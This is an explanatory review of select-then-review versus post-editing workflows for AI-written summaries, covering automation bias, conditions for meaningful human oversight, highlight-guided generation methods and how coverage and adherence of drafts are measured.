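# Select-then-review workflows for machine-written drafts: do they keep users in control?

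## Drafts, reviewers and what it means to stay in control

Suppose a language model writes a two-page summary of an 80-page inspection report on a city's bridges, and a policy officer at the city council has to sign the summary. The councillors will read only those two pages. If the summary gives the wrong year for a repair, or leaves out the one bridge the inspectors wanted closed, the officer is responsible.

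The officer can produce those two pages in two ways. In *post-editing*, the model summarizes the whole report unaided, and the officer then corrects the result. In *select-then-review*, the officer first goes through the report and marks the passages that the summary should draw on, called *highlights*. The model writes from the highlights, and the officer checks and edits the result. Some systems also propose highlights, which the user can accept, trim or reject. *SUMMHELPER* (Slobodkin, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) describes one such system, a research prototype of the same name, and reports the only direct comparison of the two workflows to date, with six participants. In both workflows, the *source* is the document that the summary draws on, and the *draft* is the text that the model produces for a person to review before anyone uses it.

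*The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (Draxler, Werner and colleagues, 2023) reports two studies, with 30 and 96 participants, in which GPT-3, an early large language model, wrote personal texts for the participants. They did not consider themselves the owners or authors of these texts, but they often did not disclose that an AI had written them. They felt more ownership when they had more influence over the text, which is one reason to expect people to prefer a workflow that lets them choose the content. However, a text that feels like their own can still contain factual errors, such as a wrong year.

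### What goes wrong in a draft, and why reviewers miss it

An *extractive* summariser picks sentences from the source and copies them unchanged. An *abstractive* one writes new sentences, which is how large language models normally summarise. Extractive summaries are unlikely to contain invented claims, but they can still mislead, for instance by including the statement that a bridge is safe and omitting the exception in the next sentence. Abstractive summaries read better and can combine facts from distant pages, but each new sentence may introduce an error.

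*Unsupported content* is anything in a draft that has no basis in the source. Researchers often call it hallucination. An invented inspection date counts, and so does a true fact that the model brought in from elsewhere, since the officer cannot trace it to the report. An *omission* is something that the draft should contain and does not. Omissions are awkward to find because there is nothing on the page to look at. When Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, the seven that no AI reviewer caught were all omissions. (Those reviewers were machines, so the result carries over to people only by analogy.)

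Select-then-review adds a kind of error that post-editing does not have, because a sentence in the draft can be faithful to the report and still come from a passage the officer chose not to highlight. Slobodkin and colleagues therefore expect users to check for content that nobody highlighted as well as for highlighted content that is missing. In post-editing there is no record of what the user wanted, so the reviewer has to remember it while checking the draft.

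Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. Seventy per cent thought that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and about three quarters of those who answered a question on checking said they check its output at least some of the time. But people were reporting their own checking habits, and someone can check a text and still miss its mistakes.

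One reason is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) quotes an older description, in which people use the automated result "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". That is, they stop looking for an answer because they already have one. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the risks of general-purpose AI, describes two forms of the bias: people overlook problems that a system fails to flag, and they act on wrong advice. The officer who never notices the missing bridge is an example of the first, and the officer who lets the wrong year stand is an example of the second.

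The strength of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether the person has to account for the result. Bengio and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI more favourably. Designers can do little about people's attitudes but quite a lot about the effort corrections take, so the choice of workflow might make a difference.

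### Where select-then-review sits among the ways of writing with a model

Cheng, Smith-Renner and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping the Design Space of Human-AI Interaction in Text Summarization*, screened 692 papers and kept the 70 in which a person and an AI system produce a text together. They found five kinds of interaction, which differ in what the person does, who acts first, and whether the model revises its text in response.

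| Interaction | What the person does | Who starts | Does the model revise in response? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guiding model output | Sets preferences before the model writes, such as keywords, length, style, or the parts of the source to use | Person | No |
| Selecting or rating model output | Picks one of several finished texts, or scores them | Model | No |
| Post-editing | Corrects a text that the model has drafted | Model | No |
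| Interactive editing | Changes part of a draft, after which the model updates the text | Model | Yes |
| Writing with model assistance | Writes, and takes or ignores suggestions along the way | Person | Yes |

Highlighting is a form of guiding, the category in which Cheng and colleagues list interfaces that let people select or deselect chunks of the input text. In their scheme, guiding ends when the model delivers its text, so the person has no say afterwards. In post-editing, the person gets a say only after the model has determined what the summary is about. Select-then-review combines guiding with post-editing, so the person acts both before and after the model writes. After interviewing 16 users, Cheng and colleagues recommended offering an editing step with every kind of interaction.

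The taxonomy fits less neatly when the system proposes the highlights. The person then chooses among the model's proposals, which looks much like selecting model output, except that the candidates are source passages rather than finished summaries. If automation bias affects people who read drafts, it may well also affect people who read suggested highlights, one stage earlier. The taxonomy also dates from 2022, before chatbots became everyday tools. A user who tells a chatbot to shorten the middle paragraph and then reads the new version is doing something close to interactive editing, which neither workflow, strictly defined, includes.

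### Felt control, confidence and errors

A comparison of the workflows can look at three outcomes, two of which are measured with questionnaires. *Felt control* is how far users report that they determined the result. *Confidence in the final text* is how sure they are that it is correct and fit to use. These two can differ, since an officer who trusts the model and signs its draft unchanged is confident in the text but has determined almost nothing in it.

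The remaining outcome, the *ability to correct errors*, is a matter of behaviour. Its measure is the *catch rate*, the share of the errors present in a draft that the reviewer corrects before the text is used. A catch rate needs some care in reading. If a draft contains *E* errors, the reviewer's catch rate is *c*, and the reviewer introduces *A* new errors while editing, then the number of errors in the text that goes out is

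*E*(1 − *c*) + *A*.

If a draft has ten errors and the reviewer catches 60% of them, four remain, assuming the review adds no new ones. If a draft has three errors and the reviewer catches a third of them, two remain on the same assumption. The second reviewer has a lower catch rate but signs off on a text with fewer errors, because the draft had fewer at the start. A workflow can therefore help by improving the draft, the review, or both, and a study that reports only the catch rate doesn't show whether the draft improved.

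*A* is not always zero either. In *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026), beginners revised AI-written descriptions of videos. Most editors left certain subtle errors in place, and one changed "chili sauce" to "ketchup" when the video showed only an unidentifiable red sauce.

*Actual control* is the extent to which the final text contains what the user chose and is free of errors the user would have rejected. This definition is stricter than the usual one in research on writing tools. For example, *From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026) adopts Draxler and colleagues' definition of objective control as "the degree of influence that users have over the AI-generated text". An officer with an open text box can influence every word of the summary and still leave in the wrong year, which is what the councillors will care about.

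Someone could feel in control without being so. The officer rewrites the opening sentence, tones down two adjectives and moves a paragraph. The summary now sounds like the officer's own work, but the wrong year is still in paragraph four. A participant in *Where Do I 'Add the Egg'?* (2025), a study of creative writing with AI, compared this to the egg that bakers add to a ready-made mix, which the cake does not need but makes it feel home-made.

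Rismani and colleagues came close to producing such a case in an experiment. They asked 48 people to write a cover letter with an assistant that offered five suggestions at a time, two of which contained a deliberate spelling or grammar mistake. Some participants watched a video on how to use the assistant, and the others watched a longer one that also explained how it works. The second group found the assistant easier to use but wrote letters with more grammatical errors. Ease of use is not the same as felt control, so the example is imperfect. The study is also small, and its pilot pointed the other way. The pilot had eight participants, which is still more than the direct comparison of select-then-review with post-editing had. In the pilot, 22% of the suggestions accepted by people who knew only how to use the tool contained errors, against 11% for those who also knew how it works.

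The reverse also happens. In *The Role of Inclusion, Control, and Ownership in Workplace AI-Mediated Communication* (2023), some participants wrote messages with help from a model that sounded hesitant, and others used one that sounded self-assured. People with the self-assured model reported less control over the writing process (p = 0.004) and over the final message (p = 0.046, just under the usual 0.05 threshold). But a confident tone doesn't stop a writer from editing. Someone who turned down every bad suggestion from the self-assured model could end up with exactly the intended message and still feel led. If tone alone can change how people answer a questionnaire about control, the questionnaire cannot replace a count of the errors left in the text.

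### When review counts as oversight

Sterz and colleagues take the purpose of human oversight to be reducing risk. They argue that serving this purpose requires power to affect the outcome, sufficient knowledge of the situation, self-control, and the intention to do the job properly. For someone reviewing a draft, this means seeing what is wrong and being able to change it before the text is used.

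An officer who has only the two pages cannot find a wrong year in them, however carefully they read, because it looks just like a right one. They also need the report, time to consult it, and a way to get from a sentence in the draft to the passage behind it. Sterz and colleagues require enough knowledge to recognise the risk and know what to do about it, but not perfect knowledge.

A "mere observer" cannot change the text, and neither can a person with "pseudo-options", which are controls that appear to work but don't. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a malfunctioning stop button. In an office, a pseudo-option might be a comment field that nobody reads, or an edit that disappears when the system regenerates the summary.

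The timing of a correction matters more for a summary than for some other machine outputs. Sterz and colleagues count reversing a faulty decision as a form of oversight, and that may be good enough for a rejected university application. But correcting a summary does much less good once the councillors have voted on the basis of it.

Self-control and intention depend on the job as much as on the person. An officer with forty summaries to clear by five o'clock may have the report open and full editing rights and still not review anything properly. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adopts the four conditions and argues that designers can at least make the work motivating enough that people want to do it well. Sterz and colleagues set out the case of sceptics, who worry that human oversight mainly serves to legitimise imperfect systems. That worry seems right about any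 sign-off that fails these conditions, because it gives the councillors someone to blame without changing the summary.

Laws nonetheless rely on human review. Article 14 of the EU AI Act (European Commission consolidated text) requires that the people who oversee a high-risk AI system be able to interpret its output correctly, to disregard, override or reverse it, and to stay aware of automation bias. The article was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for systems covered by its rules on product safety. An ordinary office summariser falls outside the article unless its use makes it high-risk. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, finds that the Act requires providers to enable awareness of the bias but does not adequately address the design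 and working context that cause it.

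## Selecting the source content

In SUMMHELPER, a prototype by Slobodkin and colleagues, the user uploads a document and drags the mouse over any passage that the summary should include. Clicking a magic-wand icon brings up suggested highlights in pale yellow. When the user points at a suggestion, a tick and a cross appear, to accept or reject all of it. The user can also keep only part of a suggestion, or highlight passages that the system never proposed. The system writes nothing until the user has finished highlighting.

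The suggestions come from a classifier based on RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. The classifier learned from news articles and their summaries which sentences tend to matter. It scores every sentence in the user's document, and the system proposes the top 30%. An earlier version always proposed three sentences, but users asked for a number that grows with the length of the text.

However, a fixed percentage can produce too many suggestions when the source is long. At 30%, the system proposes 12 sentences from a 40-sentence news article. If the bridge report has 2,400 sentences, it will propose 720, but the officer's two pages have room for perhaps 60. The officer would have to reject more than nine in ten suggestions, so a cap based on the length of the summary would make more sense for long reports.

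The classifier also has no information about the summary's readers, so it proposes the same sentences to the policy officer as to a bridge engineer. Slobodkin and colleagues acknowledge that the suggestions mainly suit generic summaries and leave the tailoring to the user. They add that developers can easily swap in a different model. A current language model could take the readers into account if the user described them.

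### Reading before there is a draft

In post-editing, the officer can start with the draft and may never open the report. Select-then-review makes that harder, because the officer has to open the report to highlight anything. The officer also has to judge what matters without a finished text to defer to. Suppose that on page 71 the inspectors recommend closing a bridge. A draft can omit the recommendation without showing that anything is missing, but during selection the recommendation is on the page, and the officer either marks it or passes over it.

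Limited evidence suggests that people like to contribute before the model does. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested several ways of interrupting a chatbot's users, including one that asked for their position before the model wrote. Ownership ratings rose comparatively little with this interface, but it was the second most popular choice when participants later named the one that had given them the greatest sense of ownership. In *PeerPen* (2026), a study of a writing aid for online mental health support, one participant wanted to write first and have the AI clean up afterwards, and another had found that this order worked best. Highlighting also lets users go first, but they contribute less because they are selecting words that the report's authors wrote.

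Users can also mark a passage without understanding it. *A closer look at students’ knowledge of effective learning strategies* reviews research that found highlighting generally helps students learn no more than reading does, unless they have training or a good sense of how the text is organised.

In *AI Personalization Paradox*, Qin, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 46 people read two opposing newspaper articles on a topic such as vaping and then write a short essay. Participants could request suggestions from GPT-4.1, a language model. The suggestions drew only on passages the participant had highlighted in one group, and on the full articles, regardless of highlighting, in the other. All participants knew which rule applied to them.

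| Average per participant | Suggestions from highlights only | Suggestions from full articles |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the articles' words highlighted | 45% | 5% |
| Reading time | 570 seconds | 393 seconds |
| Share of suggested passages accepted | 49% | 31% |
| Share of the essay made up of unchanged AI words | 92% | 71% |
| Sense of autonomy (1 to 7) | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| Sense of ownership (1 to 7) | 3.7 | 4.8 |

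The people whose highlights fed the model spent longer reading, but they marked almost half the text and felt less in control of the model's output. Within that group, those who highlighted more also tended to feel less ownership (r = −0.45). Qin and colleagues call this "feeding the AI", meaning that people highlight to give the model material and no longer to sort out what matters. The researchers infer this motive from logs and questionnaires, but their interpretation is plausible.

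This is the best evidence against expecting highlights to give users a sense of control, although it is not a comparison with post-editing, because both groups put their essays together themselves, inserting suggestions where they wanted them. Highlights also worked differently than they do in SUMMHELPER. In Qin and colleagues' tool, a highlight allowed the model to use a passage, so extra highlights had almost no downside for the user. In SUMMHELPER, the draft is supposed to cover everything highlighted, so someone who marks half the report is asking for a draft full of things they don't need, which may discourage careless marking.

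Qin and colleagues suggest that tools warn users whose highlights are too broad. They also suggest separating the highlights people make for their own reading from those that go to the model. The second idea seems especially useful for an officer who marks a passage because it is confusing and doesn't want it in the summary.

### Suggestions, spans and the number of documents

Whether to offer suggestions or a blank page is mainly a trade-off between saving users work and leaving the choice to them. Joshi and Vogel (2025), in *Designing and Evaluating AI Margin Notes in Document Reader Software*, measured part of this trade-off. Thirty people read documents of about 500 words and added three AI-written summaries of passages to the margin of each. They selected the passages themselves in one document, and in another they pressed a button and the AI selected all three.

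Choosing the source content by hand took participants 39 seconds longer than pressing a button to have the AI choose it, and felt like more effort. But the median rating for ownership was 50 out of 100 when they chose by hand, against 7 with the button, and 23 of the 30 participants ranked choosing by hand first. Comprehension scores two hours later did not differ measurably between the two methods. The AI's selections were longer and tended to come from the start of the document, while people spread theirs more evenly.

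However, people who pressed the button could not drop or trim individual selections, only regenerate all three. The experiment compares full choice with almost none, and SUMMHELPER's suggestions lie somewhere in between. The case for suggestions is probably stronger for longer documents. An extra 39 seconds is not much time to spend on a 500-word text, but marking up 80 pages unaided could take an afternoon. Slobodkin and colleagues' participants mostly found the suggestions more useful on the longer of their two articles.

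The timing of the suggestions may also matter. Suggestions shown from the start steer the user to the central passages of a long report, but they also become the default. Qin and colleagues cite earlier research in which people tended to stay with a system's defaults to save effort. SUMMHELPER shows suggestions only on request, so users can form a view first, although they can also click the wand straight away. A stricter design would withhold suggestions until the user had made a first pass, and then offer only sentences the user had not marked, as a check for omissions.

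The unit of selection involves a similar compromise. A whole sentence usually keeps a claim together with its conditions, but it may also include a measurement or name that the summary doesn't need. SUMMHELPER suggests whole sentences and lets users highlight spans of any length. Its users often kept only part of a suggested sentence, apparently because whole sentences were too coarse. Short spans give users more precise control but make it easier to cut off something important.

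SUMMHELPER handles one document at a time, and Slobodkin and colleagues say that extending it to several would require work on both the models and the interface. The officer might well have three years of inspection reports, with three different verdicts on the same bridge. Each highlight would then need a source and date, or the model could merge an old verdict with a new one.

Highlighting several documents also produces more passages than a model can conveniently use at once. Qin and colleagues' tool ranked the highlighted passages against each request and gave the model the top ten. Participants in the highlights group marked 23 passages on average, so a typical request left out more than half of them. That may be fine for someone who wants help with one paragraph of an essay, but it would be a serious flaw for a summary, because the system would be making a second selection after the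 user's own.

### Choosing concepts or answering questions

A user can also choose the content without marking passages. *ConceptEVA* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) displays a research paper's concepts as a map. Larger circles stand for more prominent concepts, and lines connect concepts that occur in the same sentence. When the user picks a concept, the system converts it into a vector (a list of numbers that represents its meaning) and finds the sentences in the paper whose vectors are closest. It then summarises those sentences and adds the result to the summary.

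The user chooses a topic, and the system finds the passages for it. This is quicker than highlighting but gives the user less control, because the officer who picks "closure" has to trust the system to find the right sentence on page 71. ConceptEVA also starts from an automatic summary of the whole paper, and adding concepts extends that summary without removing anything. The user therefore has a finished text to defer to, as in post-editing.

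Zhang and colleagues tested the tool with 12 people, mostly doctoral students. Each participant read a paper, summarised it by hand, read the automatic summary, and then made a third summary with ConceptEVA. Ten rated the automatic summary below their own, and eight rated the ConceptEVA summary above their own. Those who preferred their own work tended to have a clear idea of what they wanted. One deleted every sentence of the automatic summary and started again from three concepts.

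All participants did the tasks in the same order. Zhang and colleagues chose this order so that participants would know the paper before they used the tool, but it means the ConceptEVA summary was always a second attempt and benefited from the first. In addition, the ratings measure satisfaction, and a satisfied reader may have missed errors.

The map also had gaps. Two participants who wanted to criticise the paper looked for concepts such as "limitations" or "cons" and found it hard to write a critique that way. One of them also complained of losing "the full picture of the paper". The officer could have the same trouble, because what the councillors most need to know might be a judgement that runs through the whole report and isn't a concept on any map.

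In *StepWrite* (El Alaoui, Peng and colleagues, 2025), the user provides the content by answering questions aloud. After each answer, a language model either generates another question or determines that the answers are sufficient. The system then writes a draft from the answers and checks it against them for missing, inaccurate or unsupported statements. It rewrites the faulty parts and checks again, for up to ten rounds by default.

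Twenty-five people used StepWrite, ChatGPT's voice mode and Microsoft Word's dictation feature to write an invitation and a reply to a professor while walking or keeping their hands busy. They then corrected the drafts with a keyboard. Invitations needed an average of 1.5 edits with StepWrite, 2.7 with ChatGPT and 7.6 with dictation, and the tools ranked in the same order for the replies. The difference in edits between StepWrite and ChatGPT was not statistically significant. StepWrite scored highest on ownership and agency, with 5.7 out of 7, compared with 4.8 for ChatGPT and 5.0 for dictation. But an invitation took 248 seconds with StepWrite and 150 with ChatGPT. ChatGPT also scored slightly higher on a standard usability scale, with 83 out of 100 against StepWrite's 80, although the paper's conclusion states that StepWrite scored highest.

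Users may have made few edits because the drafts were good or because they did not check them carefully, and El Alaoui and colleagues did not plant errors to find out which. Their analysis of the system's 375 questions is more informative. Two annotators judged that 78% of the questions drew out information that appeared in the final text. Users skipped 12%, and the other 10% turned out to be unnecessary. One participant got annoyed after about five questions and told the system to finish.

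Questions such as "Did the inspectors recommend closing anything?" would be useful to the officer as prompts for catching omissions. In StepWrite, the users are the authority on the facts, since they know whom they are inviting and when, but the officer's summary has to match the report. If the officer answers from memory and gives the wrong year, checking the summary against that answer will confirm the mistake.

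Other tools begin with an outline. In *TreeWriter* (2026), a system for long documents, users plan a hierarchy of points that the AI can expand into paragraphs. Unlike highlights, an outline sets the order of the text. But a point such as "urgent repairs", like a concept on a map, names a subject without specifying which passages to use as evidence.

### How a selection goes wrong

The most obvious failure is accepting suggestions without reading them, a form of automation bias. At an ordinary reading speed, a 40-word sentence takes about ten seconds. A user who clicks the tick after one second did not read the sentence then, though they may have read it before asking for suggestions. Logging scrolling and time spent on each page would help distinguish these cases. A high acceptance rate is weak evidence of this failure, because the suggestions may be good. A better test would be to plant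 a few useless sentences among the suggestions and count how many the user accepts. If users accept suggestions unread, the finished summary would contain material they cannot give a reason for including.

A careful user can still cut a qualifier out of a span. Suppose the report contains the sentence "The Mill Lane bridge can stay open if the council bans lorries." To be concise, the officer highlights only the first seven words, and councillors then read in the draft that the bridge can stay open. A reviewer who checks the draft against the highlight will find nothing wrong, because the two match exactly. The error is fairly easy to detect during selection, however. The system records where each highlight ends, so it could warn the user when the rest of the sentence contains a word such as "if", "unless" or "except".

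People may miss things in long sources because they get tired or stop once they have enough material for two pages. Suggestions may make this worse if they cluster near the beginning, as the AI's selections did in Joshi and Vogel's experiment. A plot of the highlights by page would show long stretches with none, and the log could list pages that never appeared on the screen. A stretch without highlights may be harmless if it is an appendix of photographs.

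ConceptEVA helps users compare the summary with the source. For each concept, it draws one chart of where the concept occurs in the paper and another for the summary. If the second chart is empty, the summary does not mention the concept. For a formal test, someone who has read the whole report could list the facts that any acceptable summary must contain and count how many each user highlighted.

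Finally, a generic suggestion model may pull every user towards the same selection. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) gives some reason to worry about this. The study had 13 language models summarise medical trial abstracts, sections of scientific papers and meeting transcripts in 10 to 200 words. It inferred each model's priorities from the information that survived in the shortest summaries. The models largely agreed with one another, but their priorities matched the ratings of 18 human experts only weakly. Switching to a different model might therefore change the suggestions less than one would hope. The models dated from 2024 or earlier, and the study did not test whether users follow such suggestions.

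To test that, researchers could give the same document to two groups, one with suggestions and one without, and measure how much the selections overlap within each group. If *A* and *B* are the sets of sentences that two users highlighted, their overlap is

|*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|,

the number of sentences that both chose divided by the number that at least one of them chose. Two officers who each highlight 20 sentences and have 15 in common score 15/25, or 0.6. Some overlap is healthy, because certain facts belong in any summary of the report. The warning sign would be a clearly higher overlap in the group with suggestions, especially if its members had different readers in mind. If the model ranks the closure on page 71 too low, every officer who relies on it is likely to miss the same bridge, and so is a colleague who checks the selection using the same suggestions.

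## Turning the selection into a draft

When the officer finishes highlighting the bridge report, the system has only fragments, some of them half-sentences from pages far apart. A model then has to turn them into readable prose. *Controlled Text Reduction* (Slobodkin, Roit and colleagues, 2022) defined this as a separate task from choosing the content. The model receives a whole document with some spans marked. It must write a coherent text that contains everything in those spans and only as much of the surrounding material as the text needs to make sense. SUMMHELPER's model does this task.

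Take a short invented news story:

1. The council approved a £2.4 million flood wall on Tuesday.
2. Work will begin in May if the environment agency grants a permit.
3. Mill Lane residents had asked for dredging instead.
4. An engineer said the wall would protect 300 homes.
5. The last flood, in 2019, damaged 120 homes.

The user highlights "approved a £2.4 million flood wall", "Work will begin in May" and "would protect 300 homes". Two of these fragments have no subject, so the model has to take "The council" and "the wall" from the surrounding text. The task allows that kind of addition. Suppose the model then writes:

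> The council approved a £2.4 million flood wall. Work will begin in May. The wall will protect the 120 homes damaged in 2019.

The draft reads well, but it misleads in three ways, each with a different cause.

The user's highlight about the start date stops just before "if", so it omits the condition about the permit, much as the officer's highlight omitted the lorry ban on the Mill Lane bridge. The model had the whole sentence in its input, but the rules of the task required it to leave out the condition because the draft is coherent without it. The user also left out "An engineer said", so one engineer's forecast appears in the draft as fact.

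The figure of 120 homes is the model's mistake. The user chose the figure of 300, and the model replaced it with a number from a sentence that nobody had highlighted. The source mentions 120 damaged homes and homes that the wall would protect, but nothing in it connects the two. Some of the damaged homes might be on the other side of town. A reviewer who searches the source for "120" will find it and may wrongly feel reassured.

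The draft also leaves out the residents' request for dredging, because the user never selected it. That omission wouldn't matter to a contractor who needs the price and the start date, but it would be an error in a draft for a councillor about to meet the residents of Mill Lane.

### Coverage and adherence

Researchers judge such drafts with two measures. *Coverage* is the share of the highlighted facts that appear in the draft. *Adherence*, which the papers usually call faithfulness to the highlights, is the share of the draft's facts that come from the highlights:

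coverage = highlighted facts that the draft contains / all highlighted facts

adherence = facts in the draft that the highlights support / all facts in the draft

If each sentence counts as one fact, the flood-wall draft scores 2/3 on both measures. Replacing 300 with 120 lowers coverage because a highlighted fact is missing, and lowers adherence because an unselected fact was used. "Work will begin in May" counts as correct because it matches the highlight word for word. Measured against the full source, only the opening sentence is right, and the score drops to 1/3. If the model had kept the 300 homes, the draft would get full marks for coverage and adherence, but readers would still believe that work will start in May whatever the agency decides.

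Counting facts by hand is slow, so many experiments use ROUGE, an automatic score for the overlap in wording between two texts. Researchers join the highlights end to end and compare the draft with the joined text. The score is a crude guide, because a faithful paraphrase and an unwanted addition both lower it.

### The small models of 2022 and 2023

To train and test a model, Slobodkin and colleagues needed documents with highlights and texts that matched them, so they worked backwards from existing summaries of news articles. For the test set, eleven trained crowdworkers marked the passages in each article that corresponded to its summary. Software did the same for the much larger training set, but less accurately. The crowdworkers had marked only about two thirds of the words that the software marked.

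The researchers inserted a special marker before and after each highlight and gave the whole article to a Longformer Encoder-Decoder, a model built for long inputs. This model normally processes each word using only nearby words, so they gave the markers access to the entire text, hoping this would help the model connect highlights that were far apart.

Including the full article made the drafts much more readable. Human raters gave them 4.6 out of 5 for fluency, against 3.1 when the model received only the highlights and 2.8 for the highlights simply joined together. But overlap with the highlights fell from 70 to 58 on one version of ROUGE. Part of that drop may reflect harmless rewording. The rest occurs because the model can take details such as the 120 homes from the surrounding text, as well as useful context such as "The council".

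A check of ten articles by hand showed how far these drafts strayed:

| Share of facts | Model without highlights | Model with highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted facts that the draft contained (coverage) | 27% | 46% |
| Draft facts that came from the highlights (adherence) | 30% | 52% |
| Draft facts that the full article supported | 81% | 85% |

Highlights clearly steered the model, but it missed more than half of what people had marked. Almost half of each draft was material nobody had chosen, though most of it was true. A third of the faithfulness errors came from the model combining highlights incorrectly, so a sentence can be false even when the user selected every part of it.

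In *Don't Add, don't Miss*, Slobodkin, Caciularu and colleagues (2023) made three changes to get models to follow highlights more closely. They had GPT-4 write new training texts that matched the highlights better than the old summaries did. They also used reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outputs, and alternated between rewarding coverage and adherence. Finally, they added a *lookahead* method for picking each word. For every candidate word, the system generates a possible continuation of the draft, and it favours the candidate whose continuation best overlaps with the highlights. Generating all these continuations makes the method slow.

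The researchers again checked ten documents by hand:

| Model and training | Coverage | Adherence |
|---|---|---|
| Longformer Encoder-Decoder, original training texts | 73% | 66% |
| Flan-T5, original training texts | 74% | 71% |
| Flan-T5, texts by GPT-4 | 91% | 79% |
| The same, with reinforcement learning | 93% | 81% |
| The same, with lookahead | 91% | 86% |

The Longformer in this table is larger than the one from 2022, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable. Within the table, most of the improvement in coverage comes from the better training texts. Combining reinforcement learning and lookahead gave results between those of the two methods alone.

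Even the lookahead model made quite a few mistakes. The ten documents contained 195 highlighted facts, and the drafts contained about 180 facts, so the model's percentages correspond to roughly 17 missing facts and 26 unselected ones, or four to five faults per short draft on average. SUMMHELPER uses a Flan-T5 model from *Don't Add, don't Miss*, and Slobodkin and colleagues found that its users also rated coverage a little higher than adherence.

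### Planning each sentence from its sources

A model that writes a whole draft from all the highlights at once can mix them up at many points. *Attribute First, then Generate* (Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) divides the work into three steps. A model first selects passages from the source documents. It then groups them, with one group for each planned sentence, and puts the groups in order. Finally, it writes the sentences one at a time, each from the passages in its group, with the earlier sentences as context. The system keeps the groups, so a tool can link each finished sentence to its source passages.

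This procedure would probably have prevented the mistake about the 120 homes. The model would have written its last sentence from a group that contained only "would protect 300 homes". The system also cuts each document off after its last selected passage, so sentence 5 would not have been in the model's input. But if the story had opened with the 2019 flood, the figure of 120 would still have been in the input, and the model could have used it.

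Slobodkin and colleagues tested the method with Google's Gemini on summarising several news articles and answering questions from a set of documents. They compared it with ALCE, in which the model cites whole documents as it writes. Human checkers judged whether the cited material fully supported the text. For this test, the researchers used a variant of their method that plans and writes in a single step.

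| | ALCE | *Attribute First* |
|---|---|---|
| Checking time, summaries | 47 seconds | 22 seconds |
| Checking time, answers | 59 seconds | 35 seconds |
| Sentences with full support, summaries | 89.3% | 79.9% |
| Sentences with full support, answers | 87.6% | 94.4% |

Checking took less than half as long for summaries and about 40% less time for answers, presumably mainly because there was less to read. The citations for answers were about 45 times shorter than ALCE's. Raters found the texts equally fluent or slightly more so. However, the share of fully supported sentences in summaries fell by nine percentage points. A short citation can miss something that a whole document would contain. About 42% of the 109 sentences that checkers marked as unsupported had partial support, and the missing evidence was often in the same source sentence or the next one.

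These times measure how fast people judged support. The experiment included no planted errors, so it did not measure how many people would catch. A checker could approve "Work will begin in May" in a second if the citation contained only those five words, even if the rest of the source sentence qualified them. Short citations may therefore speed up the approval of misleading sentences too. Showing the whole source sentence with the cited words marked would be safer.

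The model selected the passages in this experiment, so the time savings may not be exactly the same when users mark them. But the later steps work from marked passages regardless of who chose them, so a developer could replace the model's selection with the user's.

*GenerationPrograms* (Wan, Hirsch and colleagues, 2025) made the plan more explicit. GPT-4o first writes a small program for each sentence of the draft. The program specifies which source sentences to use and which operations to perform on them (paraphrasing, shortening, merging or copying). The system then runs the program. If the result is wrong, a developer can find the operation that introduced the error and redo only that part.

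Wan and colleagues compared this with GPT-4o citing sentences as it wrote. They scored the citations from 0 to 100, based on how fully the citations supported the text and how many were relevant. For summaries of several documents, GPT-4o scored 55 and the system scored 90. The share of sentences without any citation fell from 32% to zero because the system builds every sentence from named sources. Its summaries resembled human-written ones about as closely as GPT-4o's did, but its long answers to questions matched the reference answers less well. Because the system works from whole sentences, the operation that writes about May would also receive the permit condition, although the shortening operation could still remove it.

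### What newer models change

Large general-purpose models follow highlights fairly well without special training. *Multi-Review Fusion-in-Context* (Slobodkin, Shapira and colleagues, 2024) extended the task to sets of eight reviews of a hotel or other business. GPT-4, given one example of the task, scored 86 for coverage and 82 for adherence. A small Flan-T5 model trained for the task had the same coverage but scored only 73 for adherence. These scores came from automatic measures, and the coverage measure agreed only moderately with human ratings.

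The rules for reviews were also looser. A draft could cover "great sushi" with "great food", or merge several remarks about clean beds and bathrooms into one about clean rooms. That is reasonable for reviews, but a bridge summary that turned "close the bridge" into "take action" would have left out what the councillors needed to know. Readers of a coverage score should check whether it counts such generalisations as coverage.

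In *Enhancing Long Document Long Form Summarisation with Self-Planning*, Du, Saxena and colleagues (2025) tested whether choosing content first makes newer models' summaries more accurate. In the two-step version, a model first listed the important sentences of a document. It then received the document again, with the list and an instruction to base its summary only on the listed content. Another model, GPT-4o mini, broke each summary into separate facts and checked them against the full document. The table gives the percentage of facts that the document supported.

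| Model | Government reports, direct | Government reports, two-step | Meetings, direct | Meetings, two-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.8 | 83.4 | 71.6 | 76.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 90.0 | 91.1 | 81.6 | 86.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 90.3 | 90.0 | 80.0 | 83.4 |

Choosing content first helped all three models on meetings. On government reports, which are closest to the officer's task, it helped the weakest model by almost five points and made practically no difference to the largest. Du and colleagues conclude that their method consistently improves factual consistency. Another automatic measure they used on the government reports supports that conclusion, but this table supports it only in part. If the pattern extends to stronger models, the main reason for highlighting is to let users decide what the summary covers, and any gain in accuracy is secondary.

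The comparison is indirect. The models chose their own highlights and could reword them, and Du and colleagues measured whether the whole document supported the output rather than whether it kept to the selection. The checker can also be wrong. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), a paper from the company Vectara, notes that specialised detectors and language models used as judges both still struggle to identify unsupported content.

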